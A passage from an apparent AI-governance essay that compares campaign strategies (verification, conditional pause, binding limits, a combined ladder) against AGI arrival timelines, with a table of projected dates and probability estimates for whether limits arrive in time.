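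| Verification first | Evaluators at the other developers, then limits | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
| Conditional pause first | A promise, agreed terms, then a verified stop | Mid-2028 | End of 2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Binding limits first | The first limit | Mid-2027 | End of 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| Combined ladder, first round | A 28-day wait | Mid-2027 | End of 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| Combined ladder, second round | A binding threshold | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |

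If minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027, the limits-first ladder is in time with steps of six or 12 months. So is the first round of the combined ladder, although a four-week wait is a small restraint. The frameworks and verification ladders are in time only if every step takes six months and there are no delays. The conditional-pause ladder is too late in every column. With 18-month steps, nothing arrives in time, and campaigners would have to rely on an emergency deal or on powers that take effect at once, such as the emergency orders in the SAFE AI Act.

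That doesn't settle the choice in favor of demanding limits first, because a limit is so much harder to win. Suppose a patient ladder has a 60% chance of producing a binding limit, but only after 2027. If Legg is right, there is at most a 35% chance that the limit would come before minimal AGI, so the patient ladder has at most a 21% chance of producing one in time. An immediate demand for a limit is the better choice if its chance of success in 2027 is above 21%. If AGI is decades away, that chance would have to be above 60%. A late limit would still be worth something, since minimal AGI is far short of superintelligence, but there might be very little time to use it.

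If the median of 2050 is right, all four ladders have time to finish, even with 18-month steps, but the early steps may not last. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months, from September 2023 to February 2026. A ladder of five 18-month steps takes 90 months, so a voluntary promise made on the first step would have to last about three times as long.

A long wait would weaken the conditional promise most, because chief executives would leave and new developers would enter the field. It would also weaken a crude limit, because voters might accept a halt for a year but are unlikely to accept one for two decades while the danger stays hypothetical. The frameworks and verification ladders fit this case best, provided legislators write the early steps into law before companies lose interest in them.
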